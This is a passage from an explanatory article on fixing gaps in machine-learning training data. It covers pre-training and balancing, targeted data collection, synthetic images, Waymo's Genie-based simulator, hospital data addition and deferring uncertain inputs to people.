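If pre-training helps with unfamiliar inputs and balancing helps with familiar but neglected ones, a model that faces both kinds of input should benefit from combining the two methods. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on satellite images. The training images dated from 2002 to 2012 and the test images from 2016 and 2017, and models tend to do worst on regions with few training images.

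Pre-training and last-layer retraining each improved effective robustness, and combining them improved it more than either did alone. The two methods corrected mostly different images, and the combined model classified most of the images in each set correctly. The methods therefore fixed separate weaknesses, and their gains largely added together.

In another experiment, Cohen-Wang and colleagues replaced the fine-tuning data altogether. CelebA has 162,770 training photos, in which 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond, so a model can use a person's sex to guess their hair colour. For the replacement data, the researchers took 32 photos of women and made an edited copy of each with the other hair colour. A pre-trained model fine-tuned on these 64 images was more robust than the same model fine-tuned on all of CelebA, and its overall accuracy was still high.

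The 64 images included no men, so blond men went from scarce in the fine-tuning data to missing from it, yet the model's worst-group accuracy improved. The shortcut had done more harm than the missing examples did, because the pre-trained model could apply what it learned about women's hair to men's. Models trained from scratch on the edited photos needed many more photos to reach a similar accuracy.

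### Collecting more of the right examples

New images can fix both blindspots and weakspots, but developers need to target the scenes that are missing or scarce, for example by driving at night or sending a car somewhere with snow. Collecting at random is slow for a weakspot, since the pedestrian detector's developers would need about 90,000 ordinary street images to get 900 more night scenes. It won't fix a blindspot that comes from where they collect.

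Singla, Chegini and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Centric Debugging*, used a model's mistakes to decide what to collect. They chose 160 ImageNet classes that good models often get wrong and downloaded about 950,000 images by searching the photo site Flickr for the class names. They then took images that a model had misclassified, used 1,031 of them to find similar pictures among the downloads, and kept 719 others for testing:

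| Added to the training data | Accuracy on the 719 test images | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images of the 160 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 62.89% |
| All the downloaded images | 23.09% | 49.22% |
| Random downloaded images | 20.17% | 63.91% |
| Images similar to the mistakes | 29.62% | 64.62% |

The original model scored 0% because the test consisted of images it had got wrong. Retraining alone would probably have corrected some of them, so the comparison with random images is fairer, and by that measure targeting added about 9 points. Adding everything reduced ordinary accuracy the most, because a search for a bird's name also returns many pictures without the bird.

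The method needs a few examples of the failure to start from and a collection that contains more like them. Developers who have never seen a snowy street image can still search for one by name, but only if they know to look for snow.

### Generated images

An image generator can produce images of snowy streets at any time of year. Whether a model learns anything useful from them depends on how closely they resemble real snowy streets and how much of the real variety they cover.

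*When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) trained the same type of image network on pictures from different generators:

| Source of the training images | Accuracy on real photos | Accuracy on new images from the same generator |
|---|---|---|
| Real ImageNet photos | 73.0% | – |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 45.5% | 79.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 39.4% | 92.6% |
| Flux-dev | 19.3% | 95.5% |
| Qwen | 9.9% | 97.9% |

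The network trained on images generated by Qwen was nearly perfect on other Qwen images but almost useless on photographs. The paper suggests that the generated classes are too easy to tell apart. A developer who tests the network on generated images would greatly overestimate its accuracy on photographs.

Lack of variety is one reason generated images can make poor training data. In *Fast and Useful*, Bartkowiak, Michels and colleagues (2026) studied fast generators, which developers make by compressing a slower generator into a few steps. A classifier trained on 500 images per class from one of them, FLUX.2-klein, correctly classified 17.1% of real photos in a test with 100 classes. Accuracy rose to 43.8% when the researchers adjusted only the generator's first step, so that it imitated the early stages of the slower model and produced more varied images. With the unadjusted generator,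 increasing the training set from 100 to 1,281 images per class hardly helped.

These experiments used no real photos for training. *A Concept for Requirements-Driven Identification and Mitigation of Dataset Gaps* (Moustafa, Bieshaar and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes mixing real and generated images for self-driving cars. Engineers would list the required conditions, find the ones with too few real images and generate scenes for those. This seems more promising, since the model still learns from real images what cameras record.

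However, image generators have gaps too, because they learn from finite collections, and the large web collections tend to be short of the same subjects. *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (2024) found that generated images were worse for training than real ones retrieved from the generator's own training data. So when developers can search that data, retrieving real images of things it contains works better than generating new ones. The paper suggests that generators could be more useful for combinations that their training data lacks. They could then fill blindspots such as a bus at night, if they combine familiar features correctly.

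Work on simulated tasks supports this condition. Creager (2023), in *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data*, built new sequences of events from recorded ones by assuming that separate objects often move independently. In one box-moving task, software learned successfully only with the generated data. When the generator lacked the assumption, making the generated situations more unusual brought no further benefit. The assumption supplied information that the recordings didn't contain, and it would have done harm if wrong.

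People or a larger model can write missing text examples. In *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data* (Lippmann, Spaan and Yang, 2024), volunteers and GPT-3.5 received examples that a smaller language model had confidently misclassified, such as a film review in which software had changed "haphazard" to "thoughtless". They suggested a possible reason for each error and wrote new examples based on that reason. Retraining reduced the number of confident errors by an average of 22.37% with GPT-3.5's examples and 15.78% with the volunteers' examples, while overall accuracy stayed similar. The paper defines a blind spot as a cluster of confident errors, so its results don't show how many of these errors came from missing examples.

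### Waymo's simulator

In February 2026 Waymo announced a simulator based on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general-purpose generator of interactive 3D scenes. According to Waymo (*The Waymo World Model*, 2026), most simulators in the industry learn only from a company's own driving data, which limits what they can simulate. Genie 3 was trained on a very large number of videos, and Waymo used it to simulate scenes that its cars had never recorded, including a tornado, an elephant and snow on the Golden Gate Bridge. Engineers can change the weather or time of day with a written instruction. They can also convert an ordinary dashcam video, such as one filmed in Norway, into what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded there.

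The dashcam videos are probably the safest way to fill a blindspot, because the scene is real. An invented scene is harder to check. Waymo's cars also use lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, and Waymo had to train the simulator further to produce lidar data. If nobody has driven a Waymo car through a tornado, there is no real recording to compare with the simulated one.

Waymo published no figures on whether the simulator makes its cars drive better. The recalls over work zones and closed freeway lanes came later the same year, so the simulator did not prevent failures in scenes far more common than a tornado. Engineers still have to think of the right scene, simulate it accurately and include enough variations.

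### When more data makes a model worse

Data from another source can make a model worse even when it is real and correctly labelled. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, trained over 28,000 models on records from 12 US hospitals to predict which intensive care patients would die. Adding one hospital's records to another's training data could raise AUC by 0.08 or lower it by 0.01, depending on the pair.

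Adding records from other hospitals makes a model's estimates less noisy, but it also makes the training data less like that of the hospital where doctors will use the model. To predict which effect would be larger, Shen and colleagues trained a classifier to tell two hospitals' records apart and treated the hospitals as similar if the classifier did badly. For one hospital, a simple model trained on the hospital's own data had an AUC of 0.842. Adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised it to 0.855, and adding data from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826. Differences in patients' age, sex and race didn't predict which hospitals would help. Neural networks may tolerate mismatched data better, since for another hospital one improved slightly even with data from the three least similar hospitals.

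For the groups that developers most want to help, the effects are less predictable. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, combined 1,000 records from one hospital with 1,000 from another and measured how accuracy changed for each racial group:

| Hospital added | Black patients | White patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best choice | +4.2 points | +2.3 points | +6.1 points |
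| Median | +0.6 points | +0.7 points | +1.2 points |
| Worst choice | −4.1 points | −3.4 points | −3.4 points |

Adding the hospital with the most Black patients, the highest share of them, or the Black patients most similar to those at the original hospital did not reliably lead to an improvement. Chance must account for some of the spread, because the groups were small. At one hospital, a test set of 400 patients would include only about seven Black patients. The best choices also look better than a developer could expect, because Tan and colleagues chose them after seeing the results.

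They did find one useful warning sign, a mismatch between the share of a group that the model predicts will die and the share that dies. If a model predicts death for 10% of a group and 4% die, at least 6% of its predictions for that group must be wrong. Added data tended to help when it reduced this mismatch. Checking for the mismatch requires labelled examples from the group, so a developer can't use it for a blindspot until someone has collected a few.

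Tan and colleagues also adjusted the models' probabilities after training, a step called calibration. They conclude that good data selection and calibration work best together and that the combination also improves the worst cases. Their figures support the claim about worst cases only for white patients. For the "other" group, calibration raised the best result from +6.1 to +8.7 points but lowered the worst from −3.4 to −13.0.

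### Finding new kinds among live inputs

A deployed model receives examples from its blindspots every day, mixed in with everything else. Abrahao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Model Rectification via Unknown Unknowns Extraction from Deployment Samples*, propose a way to pick them out without labels. Suppose a classifier knows only cats and dogs, and some of the live photos show foxes:

1. Take a random sample of live photos and label all of them "new", including the cats and dogs.
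2. Train on most of the old and new photos together, use the result to classify the rest, and rotate until every photo has had a turn.
3. Drop the live photos that come out as "cat" or "dog". The ones that still come out as "new" should be mostly foxes.
4. Retrain the classifier with these as an extra class.

The method works because the cats in the live sample look like the many labelled cats, while the foxes look only like each other. On seven datasets, it reduced performance gaps of up to 41%.

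It needs the new kind to be both distinct and reasonably common. Abrahao and colleagues prove a condition for this when each kind forms a round cluster. If all the clusters have the same width σ, then a distance between a known and an unknown kind of at least

2σ × √ln((1 − known kind's share) / unknown kind's share)

is enough for the unknown inputs to fit the "new" class better on average. If cats make up 50% of live photos and foxes 25%, this distance is about 1.7σ. If foxes make up only 1%, it is about 4σ.

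The method suits blindspots that consist of a new class. Snow is harder, because sorting a snowy street into a "new" class doesn't determine whether it contains a pedestrian. People would still have to label the snowy images before the detector could learn from them. The method does little for weakspots. It would drop most night scenes, for example, because the old data already includes some.

### Declining to predict

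When developers can't close a gap soon enough, they can have the model pass some inputs to a person or a simpler, safer procedure. This works for both blindspots and weakspots because it doesn't require the model to improve. Moustafa and colleagues likewise expect that a car may need supervision and a fallback in conditions it wasn't designed for.

For evening deliveries in winter, when 20% of images show night and 10% show snow, the pedestrian detector's options are:

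| What the detector hands over | Share of images it still handles | Accuracy on those |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 82.5% |
| All snow images | 90% | 87.2% |
| All snow and night images | 70% | 95% |

The table assumes that the system identifies snow without error. With the earlier alarm, which caught 80% of snow images and wrongly flagged 5% of the others, the detector would handle 87.5% of images with an accuracy of about 86%.

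The detector's own confidence is a poor trigger for blindspots, because a network can be confident on inputs unlike any it has seen. A weather report or a separate sensor is safer, but only for conditions someone has thought of. For a weakspot, developers can use labelled examples to check whether errors are more common when confidence is low, and they need only a clock or light meter to recognise night. Waymo used an even simpler rule when it paused freeway rides in November 2026, keeping its cars off a whole type of road.

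How well handing a case over works depends on the fallback. A doctor can look at a difficult X-ray an hour later, but a car must act within seconds, and the safety driver in the Uber crash was not watching the road.
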